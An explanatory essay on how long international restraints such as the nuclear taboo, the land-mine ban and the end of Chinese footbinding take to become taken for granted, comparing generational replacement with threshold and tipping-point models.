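# How long international restraints take to become taken for granted, and whether it takes a new generation

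## What it means for a restraint to be taken for granted, and how to date it

Political scientists use the word "norm" for a shared standard of what actors of a given kind ought or ought not to do. A restraint is a norm against something that states could do and might gain from, such as using nuclear weapons, permitting slavery or firing on medics in battle. Most restraints began as the demand of a small group, and governments resisted them. A few have become so well established that hardly anyone in office thinks of breaking them. There is disagreement about how long this change takes, and about whether it happens because people change their minds or because younger people replace them.

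Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) recounts that senior American officials in the 1950s expected them to become ordinary weapons. James Gavin, a general who promoted battlefield nuclear weapons, wrote in 1958 that they would "become conventional" because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the smaller ones would inevitably gain conventional status. By 2005 Tannenwald was describing the uses these men had in mind, such as strikes on troops in a limited war, as "practically unthinkable". She calls the prohibition on first use a taboo, meaning a strong prohibition that people feel it is unthinkable to break, and not only harmful to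 their interests. In her account, the taboo is the belief about nuclear use, which is distinct from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945.

Much clearly changed between Radford's prediction and Tannenwald's article, but it is harder to say when the change was complete, or whether it is complete now.

### The life cycle of a norm

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink give the standard account of how norms develop. They divide the process into emergence, cascade and internalization, and argue that different actors with different motives drive each stage.

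New norms emerge through norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper conduct who set out to persuade others. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people without empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Entrepreneurs always have to contend with existing norms. Commanders in Dunant's day treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and his circle had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and they usually need governments to write the norm into international rules before it can spread far, although women's suffrage spread without this.

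Once enough states have adopted a norm, others follow quickly. The share of states needed is the tipping point, and the rapid spread that follows is a norm cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, tentatively, that the tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states count for more than others. Their example is the campaign against anti-personnel land mines. In May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it in the middle of the year. The norm cascaded even though the United States stayed out, and by December 124 states had joined the Ottawa treaty.

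During a cascade, pressure from abroad matters more than pressure at home. Governments, international organisations and campaign networks praise those who conform and censure those who do not, sometimes backing their words with material sanctions. Laggards give way because they want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. A government can have all of these motives without believing in the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theory of why norms tip into a cascade or when to expect it.

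Internalization is the process by which actors come to follow a norm without calculation or debate. Once the process is complete, the norm is taken for granted, meaning nobody seriously considers breaking it. For example, few people now argue about whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe two routes to this end state. One is professional training, which passes on values along with technical knowledge. Doctors learn to value life above all else, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain strategic goals. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. As professionals fill ministries and international bodies, policy takes on the values of their professions. The other route is repeated practice that becomes habit. They borrow this idea from an older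 theory of European integration, in which officials who work together on technical tasks come to trust one another, the trust becomes habitual, and in time they identify with each other and change their views of what is proper. Tannenwald sees a similar mechanism in nuclear restraint. Years without a nuclear strike, whether because of deterrence, a shortage of bombs or chance, built up a convention, which gave rise to an obligation.

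The two routes, training and habit, probably work at different speeds. Training mostly reaches people who are entering a profession, so a norm that depends on it spreads through an institution about as fast as the institution replaces its staff. Habit works on people already in post and could take hold within a single career. Whether a restraint needs a new generation depends a good deal on whether it spreads mainly through training or through habit.

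### Compliance, ratification and approval

Three things that are easier to observe than internalization often stand in for it, and each can come apart from it.

Compliance is behaviour that fits the norm, whatever the motive. On 31 March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower met his National Security Council and a group of civilian consultants. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), one consultant urged the use of "a couple of atomic weapons" in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on allies, who expected to be the battleground in an atomic war, would be very serious. He and Secretary of State Dulles agreed completely that "somehow or other the tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that world opinion at the time ruled out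 using the bomb. In another discussion published by the State Department, Eisenhower thought atomic weapons might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than conventional ones against dug-in troops. The United States did not use atomic weapons in Korea, so a historian who looked only at behaviour would find a working restraint in 1953, even though the president wanted to get rid of it.

Ratifying a treaty is no better a sign that a restraint is taken for granted. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn’t a Norm*, argues that law and norms are separate, since governments sometimes ratify a treaty without believing in it or intending to keep it. The United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, but in a 2016 Reuters poll that she cites, 63 per cent of Americans said that torture was often or sometimes justified, and only 15 per cent said that it never was. A norm can also grow without a matching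 law. No nuclear-armed state has accepted a treaty that bans nuclear use outright, and American government lawyers kept defending the legality of defensive use while the taboo grew.

The public can also approve of a restraint well before the people who would have to keep it do. Tannenwald reports that in 1950, 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which a communist-led peace organisation had started. Three years later Eisenhower's government adopted a policy paper under which, in a war, it would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense Departments disagreed about what that sentence meant. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, took it as permission to plan, and wanted the president to decide on use case by case. Even on that milder reading, nuclear use was an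 option to weigh, with the loss of allies' support as one of its drawbacks.

Anyone dating internalization has to specify who has internalized the restraint. For most restraints on weapons, the people who matter are the leaders, officials, officers and experts whose decisions keep or break the rule. Opinion polls measure their views only indirectly.

### Where the clock starts and where it stops

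Anyone who gives a figure for how long a restraint took has chosen two dates, often without mentioning it.

The time a restraint takes to become taken for granted can be measured from the first organised campaign. This covers the whole effort, but the date depends on what the historian considers a campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink's figure of more than eighty years for women's suffrage to reach its tipping point runs from the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848 to 1930. Counting from the first international suffrage association in 1904 reduces it to 26 years. Another possible start is the first treaty, which has a precise date but can come late. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a treaty's entry into force may show roughly when a norm has gained its critical mass of supporters, so counting from there leaves out all the years of persuasion. A third option is the first test under pressure, meaning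 the first time an actor who could break the restraint had a real reason to do so and held back. For restraints on weapons this is the most informative start, because until then nobody knows whether the rule will hold against a strong temptation.

The end date is just as open to choice. One option is the point at which debate stops. People who break a norm, or want to, feel obliged to explain themselves, and their arguments leave a record. Finnemore and Sikkink took American officials' efforts to justify keeping land mines in Korea as a sign that the officials recognised the new norm. When such justifications stop, it may be because the norm is taken for granted or because it has been forgotten, and the lack of debate alone can't show which.

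A stricter stopping point is the date when officials no longer list the forbidden act among their options. This comes closest to the definition of taken for granted, but the evidence is in secret papers. The record of the March 1953 meeting was marked "top secret, eyes only", and historians could read it only long afterwards. Any judgment about whether a restraint is taken for granted today is therefore provisional.

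The last candidate for the date is the moment when a breach causes shock. Jurkovich treats the reaction to a violation as necessary and sufficient evidence that a norm exists. That makes it a good test of whether there is a norm, but people can hold a norm, and punish those who break it, well before everyone takes it for granted. The test also works only if somebody breaks the norm.

These stopping points give different answers for nuclear weapons. Tannenwald says the taboo began to be internalized after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but that dates only the start of the last stage. If that stage ends when officials drop the option, it has not ended. Firstpost's *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026) reported in September that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, was leading a review of nuclear strategy with a view to "expanding options" for the president.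 If it ends when debate stops, the debate has at least reopened. Hoekema (2026), in *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, detects a growing feeling that these are "normal" weapons. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, dates the norm's growth to the 1950s and 1960s and describes mounting concern about its erosion, now that the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian forces, has expired. The test of shock at a breach cannot be applied, because there has been no breach since the norm took shape.

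*Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) finds no agreed measure of a norm's strength, so researchers have no common way to settle such disagreements. It proposes two indicators, the level of international agreement with the principle and the degree to which international institutions embody it. These should detect a cascade quite well but would reveal much less about whether a defence ministry still keeps the option in its plans. Simmons and Jo, in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, look more broadly at the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of states, rebel groups and ordinary publics. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, scholars who start from different concepts have often reached competing conclusions about how robust norms are. Some scholars doubt that any norm ever stops being contested, in which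 case there is no final date to find.

### Failed norms and untested ones

Even with careful dates, the list of past restraints is a biased sample, because historians write about the campaigns that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Their example is temperance, even though many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned energetically against alcohol. Jurkovich thinks that many, perhaps most, attempts to create norms fail.

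Suppose ten campaigns begin in the same year. Three produce settled restraints, after 40, 50 and 60 years, and seven come to nothing. On this record, an eleventh campaign would most likely produce no restraint at all, so the successes' average of 50 years would be a misleading forecast for it. A list of settled restraints is also biased towards short durations, because it leaves out campaigns that are still under way. A campaign that began in 1990 can appear on such a list in 2026 only if it took 36 years or less.

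The other distortion arises when nobody wants to do what a restraint forbids. The restraint will look settled because there is perfect compliance and no debate. Finnemore and Sikkink make a related point about land mines, where a state that neither made nor used them was not critical to the ban. Such a state gave up nothing by complying. With nuclear weapons, the uncertainty is about how a single use would affect the restraint. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose view Tannenwald disputes, regards non-use as a tradition that rests mainly on prudence, and a violation can easily disrupt a tradition. Tannenwald replies that a taboo is sturdier and might survive a violation, depending on the circumstances and on how other nations responded. We cannot tell from uneventful years which of them is right. Better evidence comes from the much rarer occasions when a capable actor had a strong reason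 to break the rule.

### Age, period and cohort

Asking whether people change their minds or are replaced by others raises a problem familiar to demographers, that of separating cohort, age and period effects. A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years, who meet the same events at the same age. Crooked Timber's *Pew quits the generation game* (2023) distinguishes cohort effects, which are lasting differences due to when people were born, from age effects, which are changes that each cohort goes through as it grows older. Researchers also identify period effects, which affect everyone alive at a certain date, as a war might. In an example from the Pew Research Center that looks like a cohort effect, Americans who turned 18 while Richard Nixon was president tended to vote more Democratic than people slightly older or younger.

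A single survey cannot separate age, cohort and period effects. In a hypothetical survey from 2000, 60 per cent of 30-year-olds and 40 per cent of 70-year-olds say that their country must never use nuclear weapons first. The younger group may have grown up with the restraint and may support it for life, in which case overall support will rise as the older group dies. Or people may lose this conviction as they age, in which case support among the 30-year-olds will fall to 40 per cent by the time they are 70, and overall support will not change. The figures fit both explanations equally well, and they cannot show period effects because everyone answered in the same year.

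A second survey helps less than one might hope. Suppose that it produces these figures:

| Year of survey | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 60% (born 1970) | 40% (born 1930) |
| 2040 | 80% (born 2010) | 60% (born 1970) |

Two readings fit every number in the table. In the first, nobody changed. People born in 1970 stood at 60 per cent both times, and each new cohort started 20 points above the one before. In the second, ageing lowered everyone's support by 20 points and the events of those forty years raised it by 20, so the two effects cancelled out for people born in 1970. The table cannot distinguish the two readings because age is the survey date minus the date of birth, so age, period (the survey date) and cohort (the date of birth) provide only two separate pieces of information, as *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2020) explains. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects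 of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* places period and cohort on a different level of the statistical model from age so that all three effects can be estimated together, for instance to examine whether young Americans marry less because of their generation. The estimates still depend on assumptions that the data cannot supply.

On either reading of the table, the average for people born in 1970 stayed the same, and the overall figure rose because younger people replaced older ones. Repeated surveys can measure this cohort replacement even though they cannot show whether everyone born in 1970 kept their views or equal numbers changed them in each direction. To detect within-person change, a lasting shift in the views of people who are already adults, researchers need a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions year after year.

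## The case that restraints settle only as generations are replaced

Some sociologists and demographers hold that adults rarely change their basic views, and that a society's outlook changes mainly because younger people replace older ones. If that is true of restraints, a government or a campaign might secure compliance within a few years, but the restraint would become taken for granted only after most of the people who grew up without it had died. The writers who developed this view were not thinking of weapons or treaties, so applying it to them requires further argument.

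### Views formed early in life

The sociologist Karl Mannheim set out the classic version of this idea in *The Problem of Generations* (1927). People of the same age form a generation, he argued, only if they live through the same events at the same stage of life. A man of 50 interprets a war through what he already believes, while it may be the first public event his daughter remembers. Early impressions, Mannheim wrote, "tend to coalesce into a natural view of the world", and later experiences take their meaning from those impressions.

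Mannheim thought that children absorb most of this view without anyone noticing. Attitudes that still work well pass from old to young without deliberate teaching, and adults deliberately teach mostly what has become doubtful. At about 17, young people start to question things for themselves and take on the disputes of that moment as their own. As a rough sign of when a person's basic outlook becomes fixed, Mannheim cited a linguist's claim that spoken language no longer changes after the age of 25. A closely related idea, which social scientists now call the impressionable-years hypothesis, holds that people's attitudes are most open to lasting change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and harden afterwards.

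From the 1970s the political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied similar reasoning to values. He argued that people most value whatever was scarce while they were growing up, and largely keep those priorities for life. Western Europeans who grew up with war and hardship would go on putting order and economic security first, while those who grew up in the prosperity that followed would care more about self-expression and having a say. A change in living conditions would therefore take decades to show up fully in a society's values.

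The demographer Norman Ryder linked social change to births and deaths in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965). He called the constant arrival and departure of a society's members "demographic metabolism", and saw each new cohort as both a threat to stability and an opportunity for change. Replacing individuals makes up for their limited ability to adapt. He wrote that a society of immortals "would resemble a stagnant pond", a line Lutz quotes in *Demographic Metabolism* (2012).

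The best-known version of this argument comes from the physicist Max Planck. In *A Scientific Autobiography* he wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", not because it convinces its opponents. In another version, quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations Max Planck*, he observed that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". Planck was recalling a dispute in which he had argued that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one is fundamentally different from a weight sinking to the ground. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and his allies had ignored him.

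Planck's experience does not fit his remark very well. He said his view prevailed because of Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory, which approached the question from another direction. Planck had been somewhat hostile to that theory himself, but in 1900, aged 42, he adopted Boltzmann's reasoning to explain his law of radiation. His remark is one participant's recollection, though economists have since tested it by studying what happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies.

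### The argument in premises

The argument rests on three premises:

1. People form their basic dispositions early in life.
2. Those dispositions then stay put.
3. Leaving migration aside, a population changes its members only through births and deaths.

It follows that a population's average view moves mainly at the speed of births and deaths.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, express the second premise as an equation. If a survey puts the same question to person *i* every year, the answer in year *t* is

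*y*<sub>it</sub> = *U*<sub>i</sub> + *v*<sub>it</sub>

Here *U*<sub>i</sub> is the person's settled disposition, and *v*<sub>it</sub> is the passing influence of that year's events. Suppose a woman has always regarded nuclear weapons as weapons like any other. After a frightening crisis she may tell an interviewer that no country should ever use them, but a few years later she will return to her old answer. The rival model replaces *U*<sub>i</sub> with the previous year's answer, so the crisis shifts the starting point for every later answer. Panel surveys can help distinguish the two models.

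Even some writers in this tradition do not fully accept the second premise. Mannheim thought that when a society changes quickly, older people become more receptive to the young and sometimes adapt better than the middle-aged. Lutz, who uses cohort replacement to make forecasts, thinks the stability of each characteristic has to be checked. People's highest level of schooling hardly changes after early adulthood, but their sense of being European as well as French or German is less stable. Belief in a restraint is presumably more like that sense of identity than like schooling.

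### How long replacement takes

If the premises hold, simple arithmetic gives the timing. Take a population whose adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80. Each year one sixty-second of them, about 1.6 per cent, reach 80 and die, and the same number turn 18. Suppose that 30 per cent of the older cohorts accept a restraint, that 90 per cent of every new cohort does, and that nobody changes their mind. After *t* years, up to 62, the percentage of adults who accept it is

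30 + 60 × *t*/62

Acceptance passes 50 per cent about 21 years after the first of the new cohorts turns 18, and 80 per cent after about 52 years. Most of the writers whom Mannheim surveyed put the length of a generation at 30 years, and in that time acceptance rises only to 59 per cent. A restraint that settles by replacement alone therefore takes closer to two generations than one.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

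| Assumption changed | Years to pass 50% | Years to pass 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 52 |
| 45% of older cohorts accept the restraint | 7 | 48 |
| 70% of new cohorts accept it | 31 | never |
| Adults live to 90 | 24 | 60 |
| Acceptance among new cohorts climbs steadily from 30% to 90% over 30 years | 36 | 67 |
| Acceptance among existing adults falls evenly from 60% at age 18 to zero at age 80 | 15 | 46 |
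| Acceptance among older cohorts rises by half a percentage point a year | 15 | 45 |

The initial level of acceptance strongly affects when a restraint gains a majority, but has little effect on when it becomes nearly universal. That depends much more on the share of each new cohort that accepts it. If only 70 per cent of each new cohort accepts the restraint, acceptance in the whole population can never rise above 70 per cent.

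Longer lives slow the process. According to Mannheim, the philosopher Auguste Comte argued that halving the human lifespan would speed up progress, because the old would have less time to hold it back. David Hume had imagined a more extreme case, in which a whole generation vanishes at once, like butterflies, and the next takes its place. Acceptance would then jump from 30 to 90 per cent in a day, and it could fall just as fast when another generation arrived.

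The last two rows give almost the same dates for different reasons. In one, nobody changes their mind, but the people who die first are those least likely to accept the restraint. In the other, some adults change their minds. The dates at which acceptance passed 50 and 80 per cent are therefore not enough to tell which happened.

American views on interracial marriage raise the same difficulty. Kiley and Vaisey report that more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against it in 1972. Three decades later, support was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, had dropped the question. Thirty years of replacement at the even rate would have cut 40 per cent to about 21 per cent, even if no new adult had supported such a law. The actual fall looks steeper, so either supporters were concentrated among the oldest Americans or some changed their minds.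 Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 per cent of the change in these views to cohort replacement, which suggests that supporters' age mattered more than changes of mind. He concludes that most contemporary cultural change happens through cohort replacement, but that socially prominent issues such as gay rights may be exceptions. Nuclear weapons have also been very prominent at times, so this exception could matter for international restraints.

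### Why it matters who remembers the alternative

So far the argument concerns what share of people accept a restraint. To extend it to when a restraint becomes taken for granted, its proponents have to explain why converts would take the rule for granted less readily than people who grew up with it.

Mannheim offers a reason. He argued that people who spend their lives rejecting the outlook of their youth are still shaped by it. Eisenhower was 54 and Dulles 57 when the United States dropped the first atomic bombs, and both had formed their ideas about war long before. Even if they had come to support nuclear restraint in 1953, they would still have seen nuclear use as an option and had to keep deciding against it. They would have sincerely supported the norm without internalizing it. An official born in 1970 has no memory of senior colleagues discussing atomic weapons as a cheaper kind of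 artillery, and the idea may not occur to them.

Mannheim also observed that successive generations fight different opponents, and that what older people struggle against, in the world or in themselves, may not exist for their children. People who hold this view therefore think a restraint is safest once nobody in charge remembers a time when the alternative was normal. Anyone who wanted to break the restraint would then have to argue for it from scratch, to colleagues who had never taken the idea seriously. The dates in the table do not show when a government reaches that point, because officeholders are replaced faster than populations are.

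Another of Mannheim's ideas suggests that generational turnover could instead weaken a restraint. He distinguished memories people acquire through their own experience from those they take over from others, and thought only the first kind had real binding power. The people who remember when nuclear weapons were seen as ordinary are dying, but so are the people who remember Hiroshima, and their successors know about both only at second hand. Turnover strengthens the restraint if the main threat to it was familiarity with the alternative, but could weaken it if the restraint depended on first-hand knowledge of the damage.

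### Who teaches the young, and why the first new cohort differs

The calculation assumes that 90 per cent of each new cohort will accept the restraint, but someone has to bring that about. If Mannheim is right that children mostly absorb what the adults around them take for granted, children in a society where 30 per cent accept a restraint will tend to grow up with the same split, and acceptance would stay at 30 per cent even as generations are replaced. Early on, a restraint therefore has to spread through deliberate teaching, which Mannheim considered less important than absorption. Absorption helps only after most adults already live by the rule.

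The young do not necessarily lean towards restraint either. Mannheim called it false to assume that younger generations are progressive and older ones conservative, and pointed to German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals. In France, he noted, a nationalist younger generation had suddenly eclipsed liberal cosmopolitanism. Ryder, as Lutz quotes him, warned that demographic metabolism makes change possible but does not guarantee improvement. By the same arithmetic, generational replacement can also reduce acceptance of a restraint. If 90 per cent of older cohorts accept it and only 30 per cent of new ones do, acceptance drops below 80 per cent after about 10 years and below half after about 41.

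Defenders of this view can fairly reply that societies do teach their young, through schools, professional training and the example of people in office. But then how long a restraint takes to settle depends on whether those institutions keep teaching it for half a century, which is a political question.

It is harder to explain why the first new cohort differs from its parents. If adults keep their views and children absorb them, nothing in the model would start a change. Ryder named some outside causes, including changes in what schools teach, peer influence and historical accidents. Inglehart pointed to economic security in childhood, which gives his theory a definite starting date but has no obvious bearing on whether people accept a particular rule about weapons. Mannheim pointed to the pace of social change. A generation may develop its own style when change is fast, but where it is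 slow, as in a peasant village, each generation drifts away from the last without a visible break. He conceded that the succession of generations cannot itself explain any particular change, because that succession is always going on.

A dramatic event does not determine which views a generation will form. Among Germans who were young around 1810, Mannheim found one group that became romantic and conservative and another that became liberal and rationalist, both in response to the same upheavals. Hardy and Willson's *Cohort Change* makes a related point about policy: the baby boom led Americans to build schools, but the size of the cohort alone cannot explain why they chose that over mass home schooling. Similarly, growing up under the threat of nuclear weapons could have persuaded young people that nobody should use them, or that their own country needed more.

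Mannheim also noticed that the ideas of a new generation often begin with older people who are isolated among their contemporaries. Henry Dunant was 31 when he saw the battlefield at Solferino, well past the age at which Mannheim thought people begin to question things. The commanders his circle had to win over were adults with settled careers. Campaigns like his need at least a few people to change their views in mid-life, even if the ideas later spread mostly because younger people replace older ones.

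Replacement therefore explains how fast a restraint spreads better than it explains how one begins, and the 52 years in the calculation do not include the beginning. If the first organised campaign starts 25 years before the first cohort raised with the restraint turns 18, acceptance reaches 80 per cent about 77 years after the campaign starts. The length of that initial period cannot be estimated from the population figures.

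## The case that restraints can settle within a few years

People who think restraints can settle faster point out that what one adult is prepared to do often depends on how many others are doing it. A practice that has lasted for centuries can therefore collapse while most of the people who grew up with it are still alive. On this view, a restraint can settle without a new generation, and the time it takes depends mainly on how long campaigners need to win over enough people for the rest to follow.

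### How one person can change the outcome

Sociologists model this dependence with thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2. Now nobody follows the first person, so changing one member of the crowd reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

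In general, let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. If a share *r*(*t*) are acting at one moment, the share acting at the next is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried this with thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is just below 12.2, about six people in 100 end up acting. Just above that figure, nearly everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, so a poll of average willingness would miss the difference. A survey might find officials just as reluctant to give up a weapon as they were ten years earlier, when in fact they are close to giving it up together.

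But the model does not guarantee quick change. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody willing to riot first. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 to join in. So at most one person riots in just over half of the crowds. By the same logic, two countries with the same mix of opinions could tip decades apart by chance.

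Thresholds also make it hard to separate the effects of people changing their behaviour from the effects of replacing people. In the crowd that failed to riot, replacing one person with a newcomer whose threshold was 1 would lead the other 98 to join in. In a ministry, a single retirement might be enough to change what everyone else does.

### Dissent that people hide

Some changes look sudden because people had already changed their minds in private. The economist Timur Kuran called hiding such views preference falsification. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024), in *Norm Dynamics*, describe it as misrepresenting one's preferences to fit in with peers or avoid criticism from authorities. They distinguish it from pluralistic ignorance, in which people are wrong about what others believe. Preference falsification can easily produce pluralistic ignorance, because if everyone hides a dislike of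 a rule, everyone may conclude that the rule is popular.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 were a surprise. Many people had long disliked communist rule but kept quiet, because open opposition was dangerous while few others joined in. Each person who protested made protesting a little safer for others.

Something similar could happen with a restraint. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's officers privately think a weapon is indefensible, but each defends it in meetings because the others do. Once a few speak up, the rest could follow within months without anyone having to persuade them. But the officers must have come to dislike the weapon earlier, perhaps over decades, and perhaps because younger officers had replaced older ones. Counting from the first public objection leaves out that earlier period.

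The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, from whom Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade", argues in *How Change Happens* (2019) that law can bring hidden views like these into the open. A new ban shows people that others condemn the practice too, and it gives those who already wanted to stop a respectable reason to do so. One of his examples is sexual harassment, which many women had hated in silence. The law made it easier for them to object. If Sunstein is right, a law can work quickly where people already dislike a practice, but there is much less hidden opposition for it to bring out where they do not.

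### Tipping in the laboratory

Hidden preferences are hard to observe in a real society, but researchers can set up a small group with its own convention and try to overturn it. Centola, Becker and colleagues did this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, random pairs of members saw a picture of a face and had to name it. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they did not. After a group had settled on a name, planted members, who made up about 15 to 35 per cent of the group, began to insist on a different one, whatever their partners did.

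Minorities overturned the convention when they made up about 25 per cent or more of the group, but not when they were smaller. In one case a single person made the difference. Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting, for example with how many past exchanges people remember.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) had participants choose between two options and pay a penalty for differing from others in their group. Participants' preferences gradually shifted until the group would have done better to switch from its old choice. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of instances whether a group would switch. Many groups kept a norm that now harmed them. This happened even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did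 switch when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits. The people who switched first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the rest.

The second experiment is the better guide to restraints on weapons. Centola's planted members had instructions never to give in and had nothing to lose by holding out. But a government that renounces a weapon before its rivals do may be weaker as a result, and it can later reverse its decision.

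### What speeds or delays the spread

Two models from 2026 deal with timing more directly. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 people with about ten neighbours each. At the start, a compact cluster of 10 per cent followed a new norm, which gave a slightly higher payoff than the old one when both partners followed it. At each turn somebody either copied a neighbour or compared the payoffs, and people in more conformist societies copied more often. Conformist societies reached a critical mass less often and took longer to do so, but then completed the change faster. In less conformist societies people kept switching between the norms, which prolonged the last stage.

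An earlier, simpler model in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018) produced a similar pattern. In that model, when the line between keeping and breaking a norm is very sharp, conformity slows a change until half the population has made it, then speeds it up. This turning point is twice the share that was enough in Centola's experiment.

Lorenzetti and colleagues also found that when the new norm had only a small advantage, people needed reinforcement from several neighbours before they adopted it. In that case, adding links between distant parts of the network sped up the change at first, but too many slowed it. A government loses something by giving up a useful weapon, so by this reasoning it would want to see several of its close allies or rivals do the same. The simulation measures time in rounds, so it cannot show whether the process would take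 five years or fifty.

Wang, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Dynamical Model for Incubation—Outbreak Transitions in Social Norm Diffusion*, explain how a campaign can seem to die out and then succeed. They divide a population into people who do not support a new norm, silent supporters and vocal advocates. Advocates win converts and encourage silent supporters to speak, but they also grow tired and fall silent themselves. If *x* is the share of people who support the norm and *y* the share who advocate it openly, advocacy changes at the rate

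d*y*/d*t* = *β*(*x* − *y*)*y* − *γy*

where *β* measures how readily silent supporters speak up and *γ* how quickly advocates tire. Advocacy therefore grows only while silent supporters, *x* − *y*, make up more than *γ*/*β* of the population. If *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.3, they must exceed 30 per cent. Below that level the number of advocates dwindles, but the few who remain go on winning converts, and silent support may creep past 30 per cent. Open support then grows rapidly without any outside event to set it off.

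The quiet period before this happens can be any length, and it is longest for campaigns that start just on the successful side of the line between success and failure. If a campaign starts a hundred times closer to that line, the minimum wait is roughly ten times as long. Campaigns that start just on the other side fade away for good, but for years an observer who saw only the level of open advocacy could not tell the two kinds apart. The model also assumes that nobody who accepts the norm ever abandons it, which favours lasting change.

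### The end of footbinding

The main historical case is Chinese footbinding. For about a thousand years, families bound girls' feet starting at about age six to eight, bending the toes under the sole to make a foot about four inches long. The pain lasted for years, and the women could barely walk. Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that the marriage market kept the custom going. Parents believed a daughter with natural feet would not make a proper marriage, so even those who opposed binding did it, and a family that stopped alone would have harmed its own child.

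Mackie compares this to an audience in which everyone is standing. Most would rather sit, but a person who sits alone sees nothing. If a column of people sits together, they have a poor view but are more comfortable, and they have a reason to recruit the next column. Chinese reformers organised parents in much the same way. Members of their societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so girls with natural feet could count on finding husbands.

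In this account, *k* is the smallest number of families who would be better off if they gave up footbinding together, and *t* is the tipping point, beyond which the remaining families follow. The reformers explained the harm of bound feet and told people that no other country had the custom. As more people came to value natural feet, *t* fell. Once it was below the number of families who had already pledged, the remaining families in the marriage market followed.

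The sequence of events fits this explanation quite well. Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and again in 1847, without success. In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against it, for their own converts, borrowing the pledge from American temperance campaigners. Western women set up a national society in 1895, and a Chinese one, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members. When the revolutionary government banned the practice in 1912, people in many places obeyed. The early bans had not reassured parents about their daughters' marriages, but by 1912 many parents had already made promises to one another.

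The most striking figures on footbinding come from Ting Hsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking. Mackie reports that 99 per cent had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919. Big Think's *How to Change Society* gives these years as dates of birth, saying that 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and no woman born after 1919 did. If so, parents made the decisions six to eight years after those dates, which means they were still binding nearly all girls in about 1906 and had stopped completely by about 1926. The change from near-universal binding to none took roughly 20 years, or just over 50 counting from the first pledge society.

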